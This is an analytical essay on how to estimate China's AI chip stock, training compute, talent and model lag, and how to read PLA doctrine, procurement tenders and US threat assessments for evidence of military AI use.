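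Assessors can easily count these dies twice. Two million dies would make processors worth roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese-made chips already includes about 700,000 from Huawei. Adding the Pentagon's dies to ChinaTalk's total would inflate the estimate of China's stock by a quarter.

### From chips to usable compute

Chips never sustain their peak speed in real work, and how far they fall short depends on the task. In the leaked transcript, Liang equates four Huawei chips with one from Nvidia, but OKdiario's *Nvidia sells one chip for every four Huawei ships* objects that he named no task, so the ratio is not a usable measurement.

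Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, modeled how Nvidia's GB300 chip compares with Huawei's Ascend 950DT in inference (answering users) and in training. One GB300 has about twice the memory of a 950DT and does the work of three to five of them in inference, or eight to ten in training a frontier model. Liang reportedly said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 accelerators. By Cunningham's ratios, these would equal about 4,000 Nvidia chips for inference but only 1,600 to 2,000 for training.

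Large clusters also deliver much less computing power than their chips are rated for. Huawei reported that a carefully tuned training run on about 6,000 Ascend chips used 30 percent of their theoretical power. Cunningham assumes that, because of failures, restarts and communication delays, a big Chinese cluster makes progress only 40 to 75 percent of the time. Together, these figures imply that such a cluster delivers 12 to 23 percent of its rated power. American clusters fall short of their ratings too, so an assessor who adjusts only the rival's figures will underestimate the rival's capability relative to America's.

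Weak software adds to the loss. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and forecasts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. The Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that only two of the models it counted as developed exclusively in China by 2025 had used Chinese chips for training.

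Electricity provides a separate check, since a large data center needs a grid connection that is hard to hide. OKdiario calculates that 50,000 GB300s in full racks could draw about 99 megawatts, before cooling. Cunningham puts 16,000 of Huawei's older chips at about 23 megawatts. A site with 99 megawatts could hold either 50,000 GB300s or about 69,000 of the Huawei chips, but by Cunningham's ratio the Huawei site would have only about a sixth or a seventh of the computing power for training. An assessor therefore needs to know which chips a site holds to estimate from its electricity supply how large a program could be.

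A power connection lasts for decades, but the amount of compute it can support changes with each generation of chips. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about a third as much energy as the older 910C to produce the same amount of text.

### From compute to training runs

To find out what the rival could train, analysts estimate how many arithmetic operations a model needs. A common approximation is

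training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the values a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Many recent models use only a small share of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token.

The Chinese delivery company Meituan said that it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates about 48 billion at a time, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. Cunningham therefore estimates the training compute as 6 × 48 billion active parameters × 35 trillion tokens, or about 10²⁵ operations. An assessor who used all 1.6 trillion parameters would get an answer 33 times too high. On chips of the Ascend 910B class, the run would have taken about 33 days. Meituan has not published the actual training time, and nobody outside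 the company has verified its claim, but Cunningham found it feasible.

Thresholds based on training operations go out of date quickly. In 2023 an American executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and people began to treat that number as the boundary of frontier AI. Western commentators have described Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as frontier-class, but Cunningham estimates that its training took only about a quarter of that number. He had to assume the amount of training text, which Moonshot has not disclosed.

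Better algorithms also let a rival do more with the same chips. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of four each year. If that continues, a chip stock that could train one model of a given capability this year could train four next year, even if the rival acquires no more chips. This affects a long-range forecast more than almost any mistake in counting chips.

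The final training run is a poor guide to the money and chips a whole program needs. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, which works out at 57 days and about $5.6 million in rental costs. DeepSeek said this excluded earlier research and experiments, but some observers still took it as the cost of catching up with American laboratories. Patel and colleagues put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million. Cunningham estimates that the final run may use a fifth or less of a program's compute. He thinks a K3-scale program would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year, although 50,000 could complete the final run in about 49 days.

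A national compute total can overstate a rival's capability, because no single program controls all of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. If Liang's reported figure is right, DeepSeek has less than 1 percent of China's AI compute. Beijing could order companies to pool their chips, but Cunningham points out that chips from different makers cannot simply be combined for one large run, because they use different software and communication systems.

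The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are the largest item in ChinaTalk's count and the most doubtful for a military assessor. ChinaTalk considers them unsuitable for large-scale training because of long-distance delays. That seems too strong, since a company could do the whole training run inside one foreign data center. A bigger problem is that a host government could cut off access in a crisis, so China's armed forces could not count on these chips in war, even though they help China develop models in peacetime.

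### Talent

Compute is useless without people who know how to use it, and their skill is harder to measure than the number of chips. The Department of War concentrates on recruitment from abroad. It reports that China runs more than 200 talent programs, aimed mainly at American research universities, and that in 2024 Beijing's universities dropped a work-experience requirement to attract more foreign researchers. These findings show how much effort China puts into importing expertise but reveal little about the expertise it already has.

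Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek had about 150 employees, recruited exclusively in China with little regard for previous credentials, and reportedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. CSIS found the company's success surprising mainly because its technical team had apparently trained almost entirely in China. High-speed trading at its parent company had also taught the group how to get the most out of a data center. An analyst who counted returning students or AI departments would probably have missed both the team's domestic training and its skill with data centers.

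Patents and research papers are easier to count. According to CSIS, leading Chinese companies were already producing more AI patents than their American counterparts, and nearly as many highly cited papers, before the United States restricted chip sales. These counts are better evidence that a rival has many researchers than that it has the few who can run a very large training program. A rival's talent can also improve both sides' models when it publishes its methods. American companies, for example, began to adopt DeepSeek's techniques soon after it described them.

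A country's supply of researchers changes slowly because training them takes years, but a laboratory's talent can change in weeks if a few important people leave. In the leaked transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek's bottleneck is compute, not talent. He had a reason to say this, since he was raising money to buy compute, but what is known about DeepSeek's recruitment supports his claim.

### Testing published models

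A rival's published model is the most direct evidence of the rival's capability, since outsiders can test it on the same tasks as the leading models. They often express the result as a lag, the time the rival took to match a score after the leader first reached it. A lag in months is easier to interpret than a percentage. In The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice*, the investor Lee Kai-fu gives a rough estimate that DeepSeek's models may trail American rivals by about 10 percent. That could mean a few weeks or more than a year, depending on how fast scores are rising.

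Comparisons by Patel and colleagues in January 2025 show how much the estimated lag depends on which models are compared. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o from the previous May, a gap of about seven months. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January and performed comparably to o1, which OpenAI had announced only four months earlier, in September. But o1 was an early reasoning model, trained to work through problems at length. Patel and colleagues thought developers could still improve such models cheaply and quickly, and they expected the gap to widen. They also noted that DeepSeek had left out benchmarks on which R1 did not lead.

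One reason for governments to run their own tests is that developers report results selectively. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates Chinese models, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models on cyber tasks. Government testers choose the tasks, so they can concentrate on those that matter for security. This matters because a model that is a few months behind in mathematics may be further behind in breaking into a network, and an average score would hide the difference.

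Copying can also make a rival look more independent than it is. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. CSIS thinks the evidence that DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's models is strong, since early versions of DeepSeek's models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. A company that relies on distillation may follow the leader closely but struggle to overtake it, or even to keep up if the leader restricts access. But CSIS also found that DeepSeek had made genuine technical advances, and outside researchers had already reproduced some of its results.

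An estimate of how far one country's models lag behind another's goes out of date when either side releases a better model. The Department of War reported that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap in 2024, but its report came out a year later and did not say by how much. By July 2026 Chinese developers had released both LongCat, which scored well below the leading systems on outside benchmarks, and the far stronger K3. To measure China's frontier, an assessor has to test its best model, and any of several companies may produce the next one.

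### What the rival has not published

A published model gives only a minimum estimate of a rival's capability, partly because the rival can improve the model without changing its basic design. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026 and an updated V4-Flash at the end of July. Cunningham reports that the architecture and size were the same and that all the gains came from additional training. According to DeepSeek, the update substantially outperformed the preview of its larger model, V4-Pro, on several coding and agent benchmarks. An assessor who tested only the April version would have underestimated what the same design could do. Armed forces with their own data and engineers could do similar training in secret.

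Differences in release habits also distort the apparent lag. Suppose an American company tests a new model for six months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases an equivalent model one month after finishing it. If the Chinese release comes seven months after the American one, the Chinese company finished its model twelve months after the American company did. If the American company releases at once and the Chinese one waits, the true lag is shorter than it looks. The assessor usually knows much more about the release habits of domestic companies than about those of foreign ones.

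Compute helps limit speculation about hidden models, because a rival cannot secretly train a model for which it lacks the chips. Liang reportedly said that the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one of that size even if it spent all its new funding on compute. If so, there is little reason to suspect that DeepSeek is hiding one. This argument is stronger for a single company than for the Chinese state, which could combine several companies' resources, and it weakens as algorithms improve. Still, it lets an assessor estimate an upper limit on a rival's capability, to compare with the minimum shown by its published models.

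### How cautious guesses multiply

An assessor might estimate that ceiling, the number of large training runs the rival can complete in a year, by multiplying four uncertain factors: the number of chips the rival has, the share it gives to its frontier program, the work each chip does, and the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose the factors are independent and lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of each follows a bell curve. Suppose also that each factor's 90th percentile, the value it has a one in ten chance of exceeding, is twice its median.

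If the medians of four independent factors imply one training run a year, and each factor's 90th percentile is twice its median, a cautious assessor who uses the 90th percentile for every factor gets 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 runs a year. But the 90th percentile of the product is only 4. Multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms, and the spread of a sum of four independent, equally uncertain quantities is √4 = 2 times the spread of one, so the product's 90th percentile is 2 × 2 times its median. Sixteen is at about the 99.5th percentile, so an assessor who meant to guard against a one in ten chance has planned for roughly one in 200.

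Correlation between the factors makes the high figure less extreme. A rival that hides its chips well may also hide its algorithms well, in which case an assessor who underestimates one will probably underestimate the other. If the logarithms of every pair of factors have a correlation of 0.5, the product's 90th percentile rises from 4 to about 9. It reaches 16 only if all four factors are perfectly correlated, which an assessor who uses the highest value for everything has assumed, usually without saying so.

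An analyst who accepted every smuggling allegation and assumed that only 10 percent of the trade had been uncovered would conclude that China had smuggled about 3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch instead used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly drew random values for each factor, and the top of its 90 percent range was 1.6 million.

Adding high values together also exaggerates the total, though less than multiplying them does. The four upper limits in ChinaTalk's table add up to 4.8 million and the four lower limits to about 1.75 million, almost exactly the range it gives for China as a whole. If the four errors were independent, the 90 percent range would be narrower, at roughly 2.2 million to 4 million. A somewhat wider range could be justified if some errors are shared. An incorrect assumption about Chinese demand, for example, could affect both the smuggling and the rental estimates,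 although a mistake in converting Chinese chips to H100-equivalents would affect only one row.

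## Reading Chinese military writings and purchases for signs of use

Chips and published models are evidence of what AI China could give its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), but they provide little evidence of whether the PLA uses it. To find out, foreign analysts depend mostly on the many documents China publishes, such as officers' essays, official plans, research papers, patents and requests for bids. They have to judge how close each idea in these documents is to being something a unit could use in combat.

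### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernization in three overlapping stages. Mechanization supplies modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and informatization connects them through sensors and data networks. Intelligentization (*zhinenghua*) adds AI to weapons, intelligence and command, and Chinese writers call the resulting form of war intelligentized warfare. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) think China has made significant progress on the first two stages and is now pursuing AI. The third stage depends on the first two. Software that picks out ships in satellite images, for example, is of little use until the satellites exist and can pass a ship's position to a missile crew.

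*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) traces the concept to the PLA's belief that information decides modern wars. The PLA's theory of "system destruction warfare" calls for paralyzing an enemy by striking the communications, sensors and command posts that hold its forces together. Under a related concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", AI would help find those weak points. The Chinese government's 2017 plan for AI called for the technology to support "command and decision-making, military deduction [wargaming], defense equipment".

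The PLA wants AI to help commanders by combining reports from many sensors, anticipating the enemy's moves and recommending a response. The CSET researchers think this appeals to Chinese leaders partly because they distrust their own officers, few of whom have combat experience. The PLA also wants swarms of drones that can find, track and attack targets together. Chinese theorists also write about "cognitive domain operations", which aim to change what an enemy's public and leaders perceive and believe. These operations begin in peacetime, and the theorists hope that they could win political concessions, for instance from Taiwan, without open war.

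Chinese specialists also write about what could go wrong. Probasco and colleagues note that Chinese scholars often discuss how hard it is to secure the networks on which every part of intelligentized warfare depends. In January 2026, researchers at the PLA's Army Engineering University warned that an outsider could reconstruct a model's abilities from its public answers. According to the NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot*, Zoe Haver of the security company Recorded Future found Chinese public security researchers who worried about ChatGPT's objectivity as an intelligence tool. Haver also noted that China's own reports often carry the Communist Party's ideology, and that a model trained on them would acquire the same bias.

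Such doubts do not prove weakness. Researchers who describe a vulnerability often have a remedy to offer, as the Army Engineering University team did, and may want money to develop it. Distrust of officers can be read as a present weakness or as a reason to expect the PLA to adopt AI quickly. The CSET researchers themselves list more concrete obstacles. For example, the PLA lacks much of the data it would need to train military models, such as classified pictures of foreign equipment and recordings of different radars' signals.

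### A ladder of evidence

Analysts can rank the evidence by how close it comes to a working military capability.

| Evidence | What it proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Theory article | An author thinks the idea is worth arguing for | Whether commanders agree |
| Official doctrine or plan | Leaders have approved the aim | Whether they will pay for it, and whether engineers can achieve it |
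| Research paper or patent | Somebody has worked on the problem | Whether the result works outside a laboratory, and whether the PLA wants it |
| Tender | A military buyer wants the product | Whether any supplier can make it |
| Contract | A supplier has agreed to deliver it | Whether the product arrived and worked |
| Exercise | Troops have used it in rehearsed conditions | How it copes with an enemy who jams or deceives it |
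| Fielded unit | Troops have the system and are responsible for operating it | How well they would use it in war |

Not every system passes through all these stages in public. The PLA may develop a weapon in secret and first show it to foreigners at a parade. The September 2025 parade in Beijing featured unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly themselves alongside piloted jets. Foreign observers could conclude that the vehicles existed, but they could not judge the software from the parade.

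### The CSET study of PLA requests

Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched procurement notices for keywords and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to identify and translate the ones about AI. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese. Their study covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and leaves most robots and autonomous vehicles for later work.

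Many of the requests closely match the theory. One buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to forecast social unrest from news and social media, or to recognize submarines from sonar recordings. One request described a deepfake system that would let operators replace faces and generate false scenes, using a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Another buyer wanted to test ciphers, apparently including MISTY1, a standard that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. The researchers suspect that the PLA hopes to read old intercepted messages as well as new ones.

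Much of the rest of what the PLA asked for is mundane, including license plate readers, weather forecasts for ships and tools to catch personnel who gamble online. One request for base security listed more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. The researchers found no requests for major weapon systems. Most budgets were small, and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests the buyers were trying out prototypes and expected some to fail.

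The researchers reached the figure of 9,000 by counting any request that might involve AI, including orders for data collection or for hardware that could run it. When they were unsure, they usually included the request. The Chinese word for "target" in a notice about satellites, for example, may refer only to an object that a camera should detect, and an "algorithm" for tracking a satellite may be ordinary orbital mechanics. The researchers also assumed a military or security purpose for ocean research that could equally serve fishing or navigation. These choices are reasonable in a search for warning signs, but they all raise the count.

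The dataset also omits classified purchases, which probably include the most important ones. The PLA published these notices largely to attract commercial companies outside the traditional defense industry, so they are a poor guide to what it orders from its established suppliers. The dataset ends in December 2024, weeks before DeepSeek released R1. Outsiders cannot easily check the findings, because the notices are no longer online and the researchers chose not to cite them individually.

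Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the requests produced working systems or whether the PLA adopted any. Some of the documents they counted only announced that a buyer intended to make a purchase, which is even weaker evidence than a tender. Suppliers should have finished most of the six-month projects by the middle of 2025. If a unit then ordered more of the same product, that would be better evidence of success than any number of first requests.

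Contracts are stronger evidence because they show that the PLA found a supplier. In *Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier CSET study, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) examined purchasing records from April to November 2020. About 1.9 percent of the PLA's public contracts in that period concerned AI or autonomy, according to DefenceTalk's *Chinese Artificial Intelligence (AI) Efforts*, and the researchers estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on such systems. Comparing these figures with the 9,000 requests would not prove rapid growth, because the later study counts requests instead of contracts and does not give the total number of PLA requests needed to calculate a share.

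In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) also examined contract awards. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of moving technology and resources between civilian firms and the armed forces. Probasco and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the PLA now buys AI from a wider range of suppliers. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon has also concluded that the policy gives the PLA an opportunity to use private companies' breakthroughs, but this does not establish how much the PLA has used them.

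### Military researchers and American models

Research papers can reveal technical details that a buyer would leave out of a tender. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters report published on July 31, covered more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, had analyzed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified the material and found about two dozen more military-linked cases. Many of the researchers used distillation.

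The clearest example came from PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. According to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, which carries the full Reuters report, the unit's researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code and then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The Chinese model could then do the same work entirely inside military networks. Another team, at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China.

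The paper from Unit 96941 is better evidence of military interest than a university paper would be, because it comes from the kind of unit that would use the result. It doesn't show that anyone there uses the model in daily work. These examples also don't show that the PLA was copying the most advanced American AI. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, so it was old by the time the unit published its paper in 2025, and Haiku was the smallest Claude 3 model.

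Two of the report's most military examples do not mention an American model. In 2024, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology described shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which could then analyze live video even when its communications were cut. Engineers everywhere use distillation to make their own models smaller. A team at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Neither example provides evidence that American AI was guiding Chinese drones, though a reader who remembers only the headline could easily conclude that it was.

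A distilled model acquires only some of its teacher's abilities. Trevor Koverko, a co-founder of the data company Sapien, told Reuters that such models remain less capable than the originals and do not make their owners independent of frontier AI. These limits may not matter much for many military tasks. A drone that can recognize a ship does not need to write software or translate documents, and a small model that works without a data link may be more useful to its operators than a stronger one that needs a connection.

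### DeepSeek and Qwen in cyber training

DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen are families of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. The PLA quickly took an interest in DeepSeek. Recorded Future found that Chinese military suppliers were offering DeepSeek's technology by the end of February 2025, two months after the release of V3. But its researchers often could not tell from the records what the buyers would do with it.

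On November 20, 2026, two committees of the House of Representatives published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. According to the accompanying press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees mainly investigated how American companies obtain and use these models. The report also includes an annex on the Chinese developer Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force.

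The next day ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) said that the Chinese military was "actively using" DeepSeek and Qwen for sophisticated cyber training. The article describes weaker evidence than that. It cites procurement records in which the PLA sought servers able to run the models for a command system, and signs of interest in "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on cyber ranges, the closed networks where operators practice. The procurement records show only that the PLA wanted to run the models. The article's wording also deserves little weight because, according to a notice it carries, AI software refined an agency's text and no human editor reviewed it.

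According to the same account, people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The visits are evidence of contact between the unit and the company, but what the two sides discussed is not public. They could have been arranging a joint project, or the unit might have been a customer asking for technical help.

A cyber unit with suitable computers can download an open-weight model in an afternoon and may never issue a tender, so a lack of purchasing records is weak evidence that the unit is not using AI.

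The quality of the available models also matters. In its foreword to the joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits without help. The developer rated it comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee also cited public reports that an attacker had broken into South Korean banks that autumn with a Chinese penetration-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. That case suggests that such tools can help with a real attack, but it is not evidence that the PLA was involved.

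An assessor who judges a rival by its capability should therefore count Zhipu's model as something the PLA could use, even if no purchasing record mentions it. The assessor must still find out whether the PLA has operators who can direct the model, has access to the networks it would attack, and can keep that access long enough to matter in a war.

### Taking aspiration for capability

Chinese companies and researchers have their own reasons to make AI sound ready for war. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented the P60, a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek and could reportedly provide combat support on its own at 50 kilometers an hour. Communist Party officials promoted it as an early demonstration of what DeepSeek could do for the armed forces. But HotNews.ro's *Câini roboți și roiuri de drone cu inteligență artificială*, a Romanian version of an October 2025 Reuters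 investigation, notes that Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents it studied had been built.

Simple arithmetic raises doubts about one claim in The Decoder's summary of the same Reuters investigation. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could analyze 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take a conventional planning team 48 hours. A team working through the scenarios one at a time would have about 17 seconds for each. That is too little time to plan a battle, so the comparison must involve either a very large team or very shallow analysis, and it doesn't show whether the system's advice was any good.

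American officials hear similar claims from their own experts. Mulvenon (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that there was ample public evidence that the PLA was "already implementing and deploying these AI systems throughout its military". Probasco and colleagues, who reviewed thousands of the PLA's own documents, drew a more cautious conclusion. Mulvenon may be right, since armies do not announce everything they field. But to prove deployment throughout the PLA, he would need evidence from exercises and operating units, which tenders cannot provide.

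Suppose the PLA issues 100 tenders for AI systems. Sixty lead to contracts, half of those contracts produce something that works, and a third of the working products reach units, leaving the PLA with ten new systems. An analyst who counts every tender as a capability overstates the total tenfold and in effect reports the worst case as the most likely estimate. An analyst who dismisses all the tenders as wishful thinking misses ten real systems, and neither analyst knows in advance which tenders will produce them.

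### Dismissing what later guided purchases

China's 2017 plan called for AI to support military command, but the PLA bought very little of it at first. AI and autonomy still made up less than 2 percent of its public contracts in 2020. By 2023 and 2024, the PLA was asking companies for decision aids at every level of command. Its early purchases reflected its capability at the time but didn't show where its money would go. For a planner whose next weapon will take more than a decade to arrive, misjudging a rival's future spending could be a more serious mistake than misjudging its current capability.

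Chinese essays on cognitive operations, which discuss how to manipulate an enemy's beliefs, seem less speculative when a military buyer asks for a library of deepfakes. Probasco and colleagues think such requests show that Beijing is acting on its words. But they started with the purchases, so the match between theory and purchases is weaker evidence than it appears. Nobody has counted the ideas in Chinese military journals that no unit ever tried to buy. A fairer test would list the proposals in one year's journals and official texts, then check ten years later how many had led to contracts and working units. The PLA might also have bought AI without any of these writings, as other armed forces did.

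Such a test would be difficult because China has tightened control over information about what its military and intelligence agencies buy. If public tenders for AI become scarce, the PLA may have lost interest, or it may have stopped publicizing its purchases. An assessor who already expects the worst will tend to assume the PLA is hiding them.

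## How the United States and China judge each other's military AI

American defense and intelligence agencies publish enough about Chinese AI for outsiders to check whether they assume the worst, and in 2025 and 2026 they mostly did not. They said China wanted to lead the world in AI and was catching up in language models, but that its weapons made only limited use of AI. Some American leaders and advisers who wanted urgent programs made stronger claims. China publishes far less about how it judges the United States, so foreigners rely on American accounts of Chinese opinion and on what Chinese military researchers and buyers choose to use.

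### Capability, intention and probability in the wording

A sentence in a threat assessment may describe what a rival can do, what its leaders want or how likely something is, and a hurried reader can confuse them. American intelligence agencies use a standard scale for likelihood, in which "likely" and "probably" mean a chance of 55 to 80 percent and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent. Readers still have to check which claim the term applies to.

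US intelligence agencies report publicly to Congress on worldwide threats each year. In their 2025 report, according to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*, they judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. "Almost certainly" described the existence of the strategy, not its chances of success. The judgment was also a safe one, since the Chinese government had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

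The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the U.S. intelligence agencies, published the next edition, *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), in March. It repeated the 2030 aim, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told senators that China was the most capable competitor in AI (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). Her phrase ranks China above other competitors without measuring the gap between China and the United States.

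The Department of War published its own judgments in the China Military Power Report in December 2025. Some statements in these documents commit the assessor to little.

| Judgment | What it describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| China almost certainly has a strategy to lead in AI by 2030 (2025 assessment, quoted by Dawn) | Intention | Whether the strategy will succeed |
| China is the most capable competitor in AI (Gabbard) | Capability, compared with other competitors | How far China is from the United States |
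| Chinese language models have narrowed the gap (Department of War) | Capability of civilian developers | The size of the gap, and how well the PLA can use the models |
| Commercial AI probably will benefit the PLA's cyber capabilities (Department of War) | Probability of a future capability | How large the benefit will be, and when it will come |

### Modest weapons, better models

The Department of War avoided worst-case assumptions when it assessed the weapons that Chinese companies advertised in 2024. At the Zhuhai Airshow that November, the companies exhibited truck-mounted drone launchers, aircraft fitted to release swarms, and a model of a two-seat J-20 fighter meant to control accompanying drones. The department judged that the AI features were either "aspirational" claims or "modest" abilities for narrow tasks. Other unmanned systems under development supposedly used AI to navigate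 and work together, but most still needed people to program fixed targets, pilot them remotely or give them extensive instructions.

The department did not adopt the most frightening interpretation, which would have meant believing the sales brochures. It also reported that a shortage of AI accelerators had constrained China's AI sector in 2024. Besides stockpiling and the use of shell companies, it described Chinese efforts to get more out of weaker chips, build up domestic factories and acquire designers and designs from abroad, but it did not assume that these efforts would overcome the shortage.

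The department found Chinese software more worrying. It thought China's improved language models could help the PLA write code for cyber operations, answer commanders' questions and tailor false content to an audience. It reported that hackers linked to the Chinese state had already used AI to scout networks, support social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and refine the commands they sent. The department lacked such evidence of actual use for most of the advertised weapons.

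These findings are compatible because a civilian company can improve a language model within months, while a drone needs sensors, communications, testing and trained crews before a better model makes it a better weapon. The department also noted that the PLA was still developing the theory and doctrine of intelligentized warfare. However, the department could judge advertised products only by what their makers chose to exhibit, and its judgment of "modest" was already a year old when Congress first read it.

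The passage in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* suggests that the previous edition treated generative AI mainly as a propaganda tool. Chinese military researchers had complained that the PLA lacked people who knew foreign languages and cultures well enough to write convincing content, and the Pentagon called generative AI a "potential technical solution". A year later, the Pentagon compared Chinese models with the leading American ones and also listed uses in command and cyber operations. Its concern had widened, but language models everywhere had also become more capable. Neither passage estimates how likely AI is to change the result of a war.

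### Summaries and totals

A legislator who reads only the department's executive summary gets an assessment nearer the worst case than the one in the chapters behind it. In the summary, the department wrote that China "continues to accelerate" its development of military technology, including AI, but it did not mention the limits on Chinese drones until 56 pages later. It also wrote in the summary that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In the relevant chapter, the department judged that Chinese leaders probably remained unsure whether the PLA could seize the island while holding off the United States. It added that the Chinese navy almost certainly lacked the transport for a large landing and showed no sign of greatly expanding its fleet of landing ships.

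In 2020 the Pentagon expected China's nuclear stockpile to double from the low 200s within ten years. It roughly tripled in four, reaching the low 600s by the end of 2024. Events should rarely exceed worst-case estimates, so this forecast is evidence against the idea that the Pentagon's published reports routinely exaggerate. But one bad forecast about warheads does not show that the department underestimates Chinese AI.

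### New evidence in 2026

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on November 18, 2026. According to a summary by the Syrian state news agency SANA, *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية.. جبهة جديدة في سباق التفوق العسكري*, the commission found that PLA exercises that year had used AI to recognize targets, assign weapons to them and support commanders' decisions. Troops also practiced using crewed and uncrewed systems together. China displayed a drone swarm called Atlas and the Jiutian, a large aircraft that can release smaller drones and coordinate them.

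Exercises are better evidence than tenders or exhibition models, but weaker evidence than combat. The commission also reported that Chinese researchers thought a lack of realistic and varied data was limiting how well their unmanned systems could recognize what their sensors detected. It found that China still depended on foreign suppliers for the most advanced processors, memory and chipmaking equipment, and had not matched the software that makes Nvidia's chips so useful. The commission's findings make the PLA look stronger than the Department of War's judgment for 2024 did, but they are not a worst case either.

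The commission judged Beijing's intentions more harshly. Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* describes its finding that China continued cyber operations against American infrastructure and "AI-enhanced influence campaigns" before and after meetings between the two presidents. The commission also found that China's forces had made steady progress toward being ready to invade Taiwan in 2027.

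La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026) reports that U.S. intelligence agencies had judged in March that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. Gabbard told senators that China probably preferred to prepare the way for a peaceful reunification. This judgment is compatible with the commission's finding, because China can be ready to invade without planning to. A worst-case planner would keep the commission's finding about capability and set aside the agencies' judgment about intentions.

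### What the intelligence agencies leave out

ODNI warned readers in its foreword not to assume that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States or matters equally, and not to underrate the problems that do pose a direct threat.

The agencies' assessment is also restrained because it deals mainly with the coming year, when even a determined rival can make only limited changes. The agencies do look further ahead when they have something to count. Gabbard said that the number of missiles threatening the American homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. She gave no such forecast for Chinese AI, which has no obvious unit to count.

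A generally favorable review in The National Interest (2026) criticized the agencies for hedging on the most pressing threats, including the most likely course of a crisis over Taiwan. It also faulted the section on Europe for ignoring positive trends, so it was not simply calling for more alarm.

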